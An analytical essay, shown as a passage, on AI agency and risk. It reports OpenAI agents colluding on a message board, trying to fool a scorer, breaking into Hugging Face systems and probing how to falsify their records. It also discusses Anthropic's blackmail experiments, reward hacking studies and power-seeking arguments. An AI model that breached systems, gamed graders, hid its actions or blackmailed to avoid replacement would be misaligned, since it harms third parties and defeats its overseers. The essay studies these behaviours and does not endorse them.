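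Many of the exercises were probably impossible. OpenAI reported that 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed. On 8 July an agent stuck on one of these tasks found that it could leave notes in a store of software packages that other agents also used, and it posted a request for help there. Within hours more than 50 agents were posting messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

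The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any exercise. They had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would search their records and reject a flag obtained the wrong way, so they spent days looking for a way to fool it. ("Believed" here means that they wrote this in their reasoning and acted accordingly.) OpenAI wasn't running any such check, and the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks.

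The agents divided this work. One agent with a large budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the message board, then sent out hundreds of assignments. METR estimates that in its active periods this agent wrote about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. The agents adopted code words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid spoiling each other's work, though they still conflicted at times. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own task but might teach the others something. Recruiter agents looked for volunteers with little budget left, and some recruiters applied a good deal of pressure.

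Some agents thought that data held by Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, might reveal how the scorer worked. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of the company's production systems. About 700 took part, including over 90 per cent of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours. A large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR couldn't establish why. By the end of 13 July, METR had seen no sign that any agent had found a general way to fool the scorer.

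### Whether the agents went rogue

Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, disagreed with newspaper reports that an OpenAI agent had gone rogue. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, adding that the agent's way out was basically to cheat. On this reading, the attack was mostly an unforeseen means to an assigned goal. A week later, Fortune (2026) went further, reporting that the AI didn't know it was hacking and may not even have considered its work cheating.

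METR's findings, published a month later, contradict Fortune. The agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope and unethical, but joined in anyway. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. At least a fifth showed clear interest in this, and about 7 per cent did it on a small scale, as a test. In the cases METR saw, they were trying to deceive the automated scorer, not people. An agent that had misunderstood the limits of its task would have had no reason to hide how it got the flag.

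Most of the records were too long for people to read, so METR's investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them. They noticed that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading, and they warn that it may have made the agents look better, or better coordinated, than they were.

Woodward is right that the agents' efforts began with the test and stayed directed at passing it. But OpenAI had asked for a demonstration that the agent could use a particular flaw. When this proved impossible, the agents pursued a passing mark instead. This is reward hacking, as OpenAI also calls it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Stokel-Walker that "rogue" fits if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it means that the model developed malicious goals of its own.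 His distinction remains valid after METR's report.

Reward hacking doesn't explain everything the agents did. An agent that cared only about its own score had no reason to wreck its own task to help the others. Many of the volunteers thought they had already failed, because their records showed them looking at a flag they weren't supposed to have. One recruiter told an agent in this position that it would lose no "scoring value". Having nothing to lose partly explains why these agents volunteered, but it didn't give them a reason to help.

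METR attributes the help partly to a general inclination to assist "peers", and OpenAI's report suggests that this inclination came from training. OpenAI had trained its models to share out work through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases during training, agents improvised other ways to communicate when the tool was off, and the training procedure reinforced this behavior. Training instilled a lasting tendency to help other agents, even with something plainly forbidden, which nobody intended in that form.

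OpenAI found that training had rewarded other bad habits too. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a positive reward. In another, the agent had to make a post on a test website show a particular time, but the site had no setting for this. The agent gained full control of the machine, used it to change the time and was rewarded again. Such probing became more common over the part of training that OpenAI examined.

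The research programme run by the agent with the large budget came closest, in this incident, to a goal that a system set for itself. No person chose its projects, but each one, whether it altered the target program, the records or the grading, was a means of getting a passing mark. The agents also showed little of Harari's "will to survive". Several crashed or ended their own runs in experiments for the group, which is hard to reconcile with a strong wish to keep running, though it doesn't show how they would have responded to a threat to the model's weights.

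After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the standing instructions and software that customers get. If the model had been pursuing the same goal in every setting, the rate would have fallen less. But a model that had learned to cheat only in settings where cheating is tolerated would also behave better in the customer version, so the test doesn't show that the tendency to cheat had gone.

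### Blackmail at an invented company

Before the Hugging Face incident, much of the evidence came from experiments designed to tempt models into misbehaving. The best known, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), gave 16 models from several developers access to the email of an invented company. In the main version, researchers instructed the model to promote American industrial competitiveness. The emails then revealed that the company was changing direction, that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon, and that the executive was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of trials, and GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent.

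The researchers also varied the story. When the company kept the same goals and nobody planned to replace the model, blackmail almost disappeared. When the goals conflicted, blackmail could be an unforeseen means to the assigned goal, since a model that is no longer running can't promote American industry. But some models also blackmailed when they faced replacement without any conflict over goals. This looks more like a lasting goal of self-preservation that training instilled.

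The scenario also resembles a thriller, so the models may just have been continuing the plot. It has a secret affair, a deadline and one obvious way out, because the researchers deliberately closed off most of the others.

One of the experiment's results counts against the simplest form of that explanation. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the trials in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it concluded that this was a test. A model that was just playing along with a story should have chosen blackmail at least as often when it recognised the story as made up. However, the researchers didn't control which conclusion the model reached, and whatever led to that conclusion may also have affected whether it chose blackmail.

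### The comparison with talking apes

About two weeks after Anthropic published its results, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, criticized this whole line of research in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" near a swan. Her admirers thought she had invented a name for it, but she may have been naming the water and then the bird. Herbert Terrace, who had raised high hopes for another chimpanzee, Nim, later studied video recordings and found that Nim was often copying signs his teachers had just made.

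Summerfield and colleagues think that studies of AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers don't share, have repeated several of these mistakes. Researchers read too much into striking anecdotes, and often lack a control condition or a clear hypothesis. Some prompts strongly steer the model towards the behaviour that the study then reports. Using words such as "deceive" and "want" also assumes an explanation before anyone has tested it. Summerfield and colleagues argue for better evidence, but don't claim that models can't scheme.

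This criticism applies less to the blackmail experiment, because Anthropic counted trials and compared conditions. But the 96 per cent blackmail rate comes from one contrived story and doesn't show what the model was trying to achieve. Researchers could design a better experiment by changing one of the model's beliefs at a time, predicting the result beforehand, and including ordinary tasks without blackmail material.

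### Whether models side with their grader

The closest thing to such an experiment is *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026). A model that aims to score well with its grader, the automated process that evaluates its work, behaves just like one that aims to do what its developer intended, as long as the grader rewards that. The paper separated these two aims by changing what models believed about their graders. It calls a model "reward-seeking" to the extent that its behaviour depends on such beliefs.

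The researchers further trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles, memos and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers kept the documents focused on what the grader and the leadership wanted, because a model that had read about other AI systems obeying their graders might imitate them.

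The grader's preference could simply be stated in the prompt, but models tend to recognise this as a test. In one trial, a model wrote that it should side with the users because that was what graders would reward.

An early version of the method tested one authority at a time and failed. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European Union law required a certain coding style. The model adopted the style, but only because it reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law. The final method therefore always sets two authorities against each other. To check it, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. The method identified the right authority for each model on short programming tasks.

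They then applied it to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of its reinforcement learning, without safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. These are the rates at which it did so:

| Snapshot | Had learned that the grader rewards finishing | Had learned that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
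|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87 per cent is close to how often the late snapshot broke its promise before it saw any of the documents. The documents therefore affected the model mainly by making it honest when they described a grader that rewarded honesty. The model could keep a promise, but whether it did depended heavily on what it had learned would score well.

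Højmark and colleagues also tested trivial preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the grader's influence over these choices tended to grow during training. The results changed comparatively little when the researchers set users, leadership and EU law against one another, so the later snapshots hadn't simply become more suggestible. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

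This is the best evidence so far for a lasting goal that training instilled and nobody intended, and the gpt-oss result suggests that reward hacking can help create one. But the method can't show whether a model values approval for its own sake or as a means to another goal, such as avoiding further changes to its weights. The o3 snapshots also differ from the model OpenAI sold, which had safety training. The effect may not be general either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a LessWrong post, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect.

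Højmark and colleagues nevertheless answer much of the criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They define what they are measuring, compare opposite conditions, and test the method on models whose goals they already know. They print some startling passages of model reasoning, but label them "cherry-picked" and don't base their conclusion on them. They acknowledge they haven't shown that a model which sides with its grader in programming tasks will do the same elsewhere.

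The complaint about leading prompts does not apply to METR's investigation, because nobody had set up the Hugging Face incident to see whether the agents would misbehave. But the investigation has no control group, and it relies on passages that an AI system selected from a very large amount of text, which makes it more like the ape studies. OpenAI later compared two sets of instructions, which provides some of the missing control.

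### Why training might favour pleasing the grader

Models readily learn to exploit individual loopholes. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games that researchers built with flaws. One game let the model tamper with its own reward, and another had the model evaluate itself. Models often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to. This is reward hacking, which a model could do by learning a separate trick for each game, without any general interest in reward.

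Varied training gives a general habit, such as working out what the grader wants, an advantage over tricks that each work on one kind of task. Suppose a model gets 10,000 rounds of training. If all of them use one kind of task, a trick that works on that task can be strengthened 10,000 times. If they are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, each trick can be strengthened only 100 times, while working out what the grader wants can still be strengthened 10,000 times because it could help with every kind. The argument assumes that what the model learns about graders in one task carries over to the next.

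*Physics of RL*, a post on LessWrong, examines this idea with a simple mathematical model. In this model, reasoning about reward can become dominant even if it is very rare when training starts, provided the training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) turns this sort of reasoning into a formal framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test explanations they had previously only argued about. Teun van der Weij and his co-authors, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, checked it on several models and training set-ups.

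When a model has learned the wrong lesson, developers usually add training examples in which the right and wrong lessons lead to different behaviour. This may not correct reward-seeking because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants will do well on the new examples too. If more varied training favours reward-seeking, as *Physics of RL* suggests, the added examples might even strengthen it.

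The hypothesis is about what makes the habit more likely, and doesn't imply that every model will end up devoted to its grader. Olmo 3 apparently didn't, perhaps because it had less reinforcement learning than o3, or a less varied kind, or because the habit was too rare in it at the start.

### Coherent preferences and incoherent mistakes

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for lasting goals by making models choose between many pairs of outcomes. They then tried to give each outcome a number such that the model tended to choose the higher one. No set of numbers fits well if the choices are random or circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. The fit was better for more capable models, and in the largest ones fewer than 1 per cent of the preferences checked were circular. Some of the preferences were ones no developer would have chosen. For example,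 GPT-4o's answers implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones.

These preferences are among the lasting effects of training that nobody intended, but it is less clear that they are goals. Someone who chooses coffee over tea a hundred times may still be unwilling to cross the road for it. The models had to pick one of two answers, and picking one consistently doesn't show that they would act to bring that outcome about. Consistent answers could also come from portraying a character, as when a novelist answers on a character's behalf.

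Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by systematically pursuing the wrong goal or by taking actions that serve no goal at all. They gave models the same task repeatedly and split the errors into two parts. Bias is the part that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. For errors measured as squared distances from the right answer, the standard formula is:

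average error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 is off by 2 every time, so its average squared error is 4, all of it from bias. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it comes from variance, because its answers average 10. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

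In every task and frontier model measured, failures became more incoherent the longer the model spent reasoning and acting. Larger models were more coherent in some experiments but not in others. The results count against the idea that a hidden, lasting goal causes most of the mistakes models make on long tasks, because such a goal should make repeated attempts go wrong in similar ways.

They don't contradict Mazeika's results, because a model can give the same answer to a short question every time and still act inconsistently in a task with hundreds of steps. They also don't rule out a wrong goal that affects behavior only occasionally. If a model makes random slips in 99 tasks and deliberately cheats in the hundredth, nearly all of its errors will look incoherent, but the cheating may do the most damage.

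*The Hot Mess of AI* also addresses the criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp* in a way the blackmail study doesn't. Its measure could have supported either explanation and gives no extra weight to failures that make a good story.

The Hugging Face incident seems to suggest the opposite. OpenAI found that the longer it let agents reason, the more likely they were to join the message board, and hundreds of them then pursued the same forbidden end for days. One difference is that many of these agents had impossible tasks, which gave them a common reason to cheat. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misbehaviour of current models as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly directed at performing well in training and evaluations. The agents' attempts to fool the scorer fit that description.

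The message board probably helped too. When an agent crashed or ran out of budget, its notes stayed on the board and another agent could take over the project, so the group could stick to a plan for longer than many of its members could. As with the letter game, researchers who tested each agent in isolation would have missed this.

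## Whether the argument for AI risk needs AI to be an agent

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to get a passing mark, and they sought another company's data because they thought it would help. The best-known argument for AI risk, which is much older than this incident, is that capable systems will tend to behave this way whatever their goals are.

The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost any advanced system would protect itself from harm, guard its goals against change and acquire resources. His example was a chess robot. In a talk on the paper, *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he warned that unless its designers were very careful, the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself and try to steal resources. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016)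 explained self-protection by saying that a machine whose goal is to play good chess can't play while it is off, so it should try to stay on.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned the idea into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very clever machine needn't have goals that people would approve of. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that very different final goals favour the same sub-goals. Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

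1. Companies will build very capable AI systems that pursue goals.
2. Some of these systems will have goals that conflict with what people want.
3. For most goals, a system has a better chance of success if it stays in operation, keeps the same goal and gains resources.
4. A capable system will work this out and act on it.

So a misaligned system would resist people who tried to correct it or switch it off, and would compete with them for resources, though it might not win.

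### A robot at a fork

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of the third premise for an idealised agent. The agent moves among a fixed number of states, each with a reward, and always follows the course with the highest long-run average reward.

Suppose a robot of this kind comes to a fork. If it goes left, someone switches it off for good. If it goes right, it can settle in any one of three rooms. We don't know the rewards for these four endings, so we draw each one independently from the same distribution. Each ending is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so three times in four the best policy is to go right and avoid shutdown. With n rooms, the robot avoids shutdown with probability n/(n + 1), which is 99 per cent for 99 rooms.

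The result doesn't depend on drawing the rewards at random. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four endings, and shutdown gets the 4 in only six of them. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, they mean that for any set of rewards, at least half of the ways of reshuffling them favour avoiding it. The robot doesn't have to fear death for this to hold, because being off is only one ending and staying on leads to several.

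The proof covers perfect decision-makers in small, fully specified worlds. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also pointed out that real developers usually try to specify a good reward, which is very different from shuffling.

### Whether training shuffles goals

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that this last point defeats the argument. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. If the two values were swapped, he would rob her, but his upbringing and his ability to learn right from wrong made that swap very unlikely. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would create more ways to rearrange the values so that he prefers a crime, but it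 wouldn't make him any more likely to commit one.

He also shows that the result depends heavily on how one counts the endings. Suppose the robot's designers replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large set of connected states in which the robot only counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has ten states and there are still three rooms on the right, the best ending is in Dreamland ten times in thirteen. By the same reasoning as before, most robots would now choose to count sheep forever. If that seems absurd because a sensible robot would see that all ten states are much the same, then it was also a mistake to infer much from shutdown being a single state.

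This objection works against anyone who reads the three-in-four figure as a forecast, but it doesn't show that training produces safe goals. The experiments on OpenAI's o3 suggest that training tends to make models side with whatever grades them, which is a reason to worry even without assuming that their goals are random.

Thorstad also questions how strongly an AI system would want power. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, power could be useful to an AI system without the system pursuing it. The argument for AI risk requires a system that pursues power and wants it so much more than anything else that it would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to get it. He doubts that language models are like this. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give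 everyone tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

The refusal is weak evidence, since the model had nothing to gain by saying yes. It shows that the model knows people think giving everyone cancer is wrong. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also knew that what they were doing was unethical, according to METR, and they did it anyway. But Thorstad is right that stealing data to pass a test is very far from disempowering humanity, and that the argument needs some reason to expect the first to lead to the second.

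### What follows if goals really are random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow concedes more to the argument than Thorstad does. He grants that a superintelligent agent, whom he calls Sia, will have desires and that we should treat them as drawn at random. He then finds three biases in what Sia would probably do.

Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The effect can be small. In his illustration with three options, she picks the most predictable one about 38 per cent of the time and the least predictable about 29 per cent. She is also more likely to keep her desires than to change them, at least in many simple decisions. Suppose she can either keep her present desires and later choose between two prizes, or take on new desires that will make her choose the first prize. Keeping her desires lets her have the better of two outcomes, while changing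 them gives her a third, fixed outcome. With equal draws, keeping them is best two times in three, by the same arithmetic as at the fork. The third bias is towards choices that lead to more choices later.

Gallow's list of biases doesn't include survival or acquiring resources. If Sia only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would delay her. A bias towards having more choices can even lead her to risk her life. Gallow imagines that Sia can either take a safe option, which keeps her alive but ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If she plays and survives, she gets the same choice again. Most of the plans open to her begin with playing, so if her desires are random, she will probably play. He concludes that the biases may be a reason to worry but don't make catastrophe the default outcome, contrary to what Bostrom suggested in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

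In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends more of the original idea. He defines an agent as having more power when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of gambles between outcomes. On this definition, surviving nearly always gives an agent more power than being destroyed, because a surviving agent could get roughly the same result as a destroyed one by doing nothing. An agent with random goals is therefore more likely to choose survival. He and Gallow disagree less than this suggests. Survival gives an agent power in Tarsney's sense because it keeps options open, but the safe option in Gallow's game keeps Sia alive and leaves her no further decisions. Gallow also lets Sia care about how an outcome comes about, whereas Tarsney mostly sets such preferences aside.

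Tarsney also proves that we can't predict every choice by assuming that agents seek power. An agent that would be happy with almost any outcome mainly wants to be able to rule out a few disasters, while one that likes only one or two outcomes wants to be able to bring those about. These are different kinds of power, and we can't predict which kind an agent will choose without knowing something about its goals. The prediction that agents will seek power is strongest when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, since being able to bring about almost anything suits almost any goal. It may be of little use in a world of many rivals, where grabbing power is risky and takes a lot of resources. The argument is therefore weakest for today's AI agents and gets stronger the further a future system pulls ahead of everyone else.

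In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler argue that rational agents don't need to guard their goals. They reason that an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, and so isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. They may be right about what rationality demands. But a chess robot that plans ahead can predict, while it still wants to play chess, that reprogramming will mean fewer games. Such a planner will probably object beforehand, whether or not giving in would be irrational.

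### Which sense of agency the argument uses

None of these calculations depend on whether the AI has feelings. Tarsney roughly defines an artificial agent as a system that has goals in the outside world and beliefs about it, and does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. This is close to the behavioural tests of Dennett and of List and Pettit, which a system could pass without being conscious.

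It could also pass them without maintaining itself. Tarsney quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A coffee-fetching robot may run on its owner's electricity, have no stake in its own existence and need a person to replace its broken parts. It still has a reason to keep people away from its off switch until the coffee arrives. Barandiaran and his colleagues would deny that this robot is an agent. They might be right about the word, but the owner would have the same trouble switching the robot off.

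The robot doesn't need purposes of its own either, since fetching the coffee was its owner's idea. Omohundro's chess robot and Wiener's bottle factory are also dangerous because of goals that people gave them. Shea's claim that today's AI agents have only imposed purposes is therefore compatible with every premise of the argument. Nor is having its own purposes enough to make something a risk of this kind, since a bacterium has them on most enactive accounts and nobody fears that it will outwit us. Rejecting Harari's comparison of AI to mercenaries answers only one version of the case for AI risk, though people sometimes think it answers the whole case. Saying that AI is "only a tool" answers the other versions only if it means that the system doesn't look for its own ways to reach the goal.

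Dung asks which of his five dimensions of agency an AI would need to seek power dangerously. He treats goal-directedness as necessary. Autonomy and efficacy add to the danger, because if a system depends on people to start it or carry out its decisions, they can stop helping once they notice what it is doing. Long-term planning matters too, because disempowering humanity would take a series of deliberate steps. He is unsure about the ability to reflect on one's reasons, which might make a system harder to predict but might also make it less inclined to seek power. A system with little autonomy and efficacy isn't necessarily safe, because it might deceive the people it depends on or find ways to depend on them less.

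The argument requires less than most philosophers mean by "agent", but it also requires some things that basic agency doesn't guarantee. The AI agent that booked the weekend in Lisbon pursued a goal. It would have failed if someone had switched it off halfway through, so it had some reason to stay on, but only until the booking was finished. It had little reason to seek extra power, because that would have taken longer than booking the trip. For the classic argument to apply, a system must have a goal large or open-ended enough to make extra power worth seeking, must take its own shutdown into account when it plans, and must lack strong scruples about the means it uses. It must also stick to its plan, but Hägele and colleagues found that models' failures become less consistent the longer they work. These are all matters of degree, and a yes-or-no answer to whether AI is an agent doesn't settle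 any of them.

### Risks that need no AI agent

AI could do great harm without being goal-directed, most plainly through misuse. A chatbot that only answers questions might help someone make a biological weapon, and all the intention would be the user's. Alignment usually aims to get a system to do what its user wants, which makes matters worse in this case. The remedies are to limit who can use the system and what it will help with.

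Systems can also cause damage together without any of them aiming at it. In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers on Amazon were asking millions of dollars for *The Making of a Fly*, a textbook on the genetics of flies. One seller's software kept setting its price at 0.9983 times the other's, presumably to be slightly cheaper. The other's kept setting its price at 1.270589 times the first one's, perhaps because that seller had no copy and would have had to buy one. Each full round multiplied the price by about 1.27, which takes a 100-dollar book past 20 million dollars in 52 rounds. The price reached 23.7 million before someone stepped in. Nobody bought the book, so no harm came of it, but the same thing can happen with food or shares. The sellers could have prevented the runaway price by setting a maximum, which requires no theory of machine motivation.

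*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower danger. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because these systems depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can stop paying, working or fighting if they are treated badly enough. As AI takes over this work, people lose that leverage, even if they can still vote.

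The losses can reinforce one another. Companies that earn most of their money from AI can spend it on lobbying for rules that suit them. A government that taxes those companies instead of wages has less reason to listen to wage-earners. If AI also produces most of the news and entertainment, people may come to see the arrangement as natural. Each step can look sensible to those who take it, as it did to the bank that replaced its loan reviewers because its rivals had. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in a permanent loss of human control, without a coup or any AI system seeking power.

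If each person had an AI system that really served them, the systems would help by warning people and helping them organise, but a warning wouldn't remove the competition. Even if a bank's AI adviser explained the danger perfectly, the bank would still lose customers to a cheaper one. Oil states are a rough precedent, since their governments can live on oil money instead of taxes. Many of them are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has stayed democratic. This suggests that the outcome depends a good deal on which institutions are already in place. Nobody has a good estimate of how likely the whole process is.

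Gradual disempowerment doesn't require AI to be an agent in the philosophical sense, but it does require AI that can replace people in most jobs, and companies would probably use AI agents, in the industry's sense, for much of that. It also doesn't require the second premise of the classic argument, since every system involved could be doing what its owner asked.

### Building AI that isn't an agent

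If the classic argument depends on goal-directedness, developers could try to build AI without it. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed something like this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He thought advanced AI was more likely to arrive as a large collection of services than as the single mind with a plan that people had been picturing. One service might design drug molecules, another predict their side effects and a third check the work of the other two. Developing new services would also be a service, so AI could speed up AI research without any system having the goal of improving itself. Together the services could do whatever a superintelligent agent could do for people, but each would have a limited task and would stop when it was finished.

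But people will probably want the services joined up. A manager who has to carry results from one service to the next will soon ask for software to do it, and if that software is given a goal, it is an AI agent. Gwern predicted this on economic grounds, and on this point the market has developed as he expected.

Drexler also argued that developers could readily keep such systems from colluding, for instance by giving them different training, information and tasks. The Hugging Face incident is only a partial test of this, because nearly all the agents ran on the same model, contrary to Drexler's advice. They colluded even though they had separate, limited exercises, which is evidence that limiting tasks isn't enough to prevent collusion without varied training.

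In a more recent and more technical proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues describe a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data and assign each a probability. Another would use those theories to answer questions, also with probabilities. An ordinary language model learns to continue what people write, and people write to persuade, flatter and get their way. The Scientist AI would instead try to infer why a person wrote a sentence and whether it was true. Its training would reward good explanations of the data rather than results in the world.

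The Scientist AI is meant for research and as a guardrail for AI agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and the software would block the action if the estimate was too high. The limit is hard to set. If it is one in 10,000 and an agent takes 10,000 actions that each fall just under it, the chance that at least one causes serious harm is about 63 per cent (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, if the risks are independent). The guardrail would therefore have to consider whole plans as well as single actions.

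A Scientist AI would also be easy to turn back into an agent. Someone could write a simple loop that asks it which action is most likely to make them rich, carries out the answer and asks again. The design alone therefore can't guarantee that the system stays non-agentic, which also depends on who has access to it and what the rules are. The design might ensure that the answers are honest, so that any dangerous goal comes from the person asking. That would turn a problem of misalignment into one of misuse, which is still serious but easier to understand.

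In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit, to build the Scientist AI, with about $30 million from donors. He told Fortune in January 2026 that the work had made him much more optimistic, and Harari joined its board the same month. The leading companies have kept selling agents. Used as a guardrail, the Scientist AI doesn't require them to stop, which may be its main practical advantage over Drexler's plan.

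### Turning "an alien agent" into problems to work on

Thinking of AI as an alien agent with its own goals helps people who work on alignment when they design safeguards, because they will then test the safeguards against deliberate attempts to get around them. But the phrase "alien agent" conflates at least four problems that need different work.

The first is that people state goals badly. Thorstad mentions a simulated agent that researchers rewarded for having few visibly dry tomato plants. It put a bucket over its head, so that it couldn't see any, and stopped watering. Anyone who thinks of AI as an agent will expect this, because a system that searches hard for a high score will find ways to get one without serving the purpose behind it. But calling the goal "alien" or the system's "own" is misleading, because it was exactly what the researchers had written down. The way to fix the problem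 is to write down a better goal or let the system ask what they meant.

A system can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is right. In another of Thorstad's examples, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. Keys were useful in training, so the agent came to value them, and in a new maze with plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. Harari's language fits this case best, because nobody gave the agent that goal and a clearer reward wouldn't have prevented it. But the goal wasn't very alien. It came from mazes that people had designed, and they could have caught it by testing the agent in mazes with more keys than chests. The phrase "its own ends" also suggests one settled aim hidden inside the system, but training may instead produce a loose set of habits that appear only in some situations. Thorstad expects this problem to shrink as systems train on a wider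 range of material, but the habit of pleasing the grader may be an exception.

Another problem is work that people can't fully check. Suppose an AI system writes a 400-page safety case for a new reactor. Its reviewers can judge whether the report is clear and whether the parts they understand are right, so training on their approval rewards reports that look right to them. Thinking of the system as an agent reminds people that it might hide a flaw on purpose, but it can also lead them to look only for lies. Under the same training, a system that didn't intend to deceive anyone would still drift towards convincing mistakes, because reviewers would mark down only the errors they noticed. Researchers are trying to deal with both deliberate and accidental flaws by breaking such work into parts small enough to check, or by having a second AI system argue against the first. Neither method requires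 knowing whether a flaw was deliberate.

The phrase "an alien agent" is least useful for problems that arise between systems, because it is singular and directs attention to one system's goals. The booksellers' programs had no goals, and the copies in the letter game settled on a letter that none of them had preferred at the start. Even in the Hugging Face incident, where the individual agents did pursue a goal, much of the danger came from the message board.

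## How calling AI an agent affects blame, law and public opinion

Suppose the AI agent booking the weekend in Lisbon claims a student discount for a woman who left university 20 years ago. The hotel finds out and charges her an extra 200 euros. The company that sells the booking service could avoid paying by saying either that the agent made the claim by itself, or that its product is a tool and she is responsible for how she uses it.

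Critics of the word "agent" mostly worry about the first excuse. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) quotes David Watson's warning that treating AI as human-like can "undermine our ability to hold powerful individuals and groups accountable". A programmer whose system does harm can blame the system's "unexpected behavior" and play down his own part.

The second excuse is to blame whoever was nearest. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. For example, a passenger whose flight is cancelled may shout at the employee behind the desk, who had nothing to do with the cancellation. The woman going to Lisbon is in a similar position, because she asked for a cheap weekend and had no reason to expect a lie about her being a student.

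### An experiment on tool and agent wording

Epstein and colleagues tested how the wording affects people's judgements. They based their study on *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait made with a neural network, which Christie's sold in 2018 for $432,500 after estimating it at $10,000. Christie's advertised it as "not the product of a human mind". But a Paris collective called Obvious had picked the image, printed it and put it up for sale, apparently using code that a 19-year-old, Robbie Barrat, had posted online. All the money went to Obvious, not to Barrat or the researchers who had invented the method.

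In the first of two studies, participants read a short story about how a group of people and an AI system made a picture. They then rated how responsible each was and how human-like the system seemed. Those whose human-likeness ratings were above the median gave the system an average responsibility score of 4.75, compared with 3.03 from the rest. The system's human-likeness and responsibility ratings were more strongly correlated when the picture had broken copyright law (0.50) than when it had sold at a prestigious auction (0.21).

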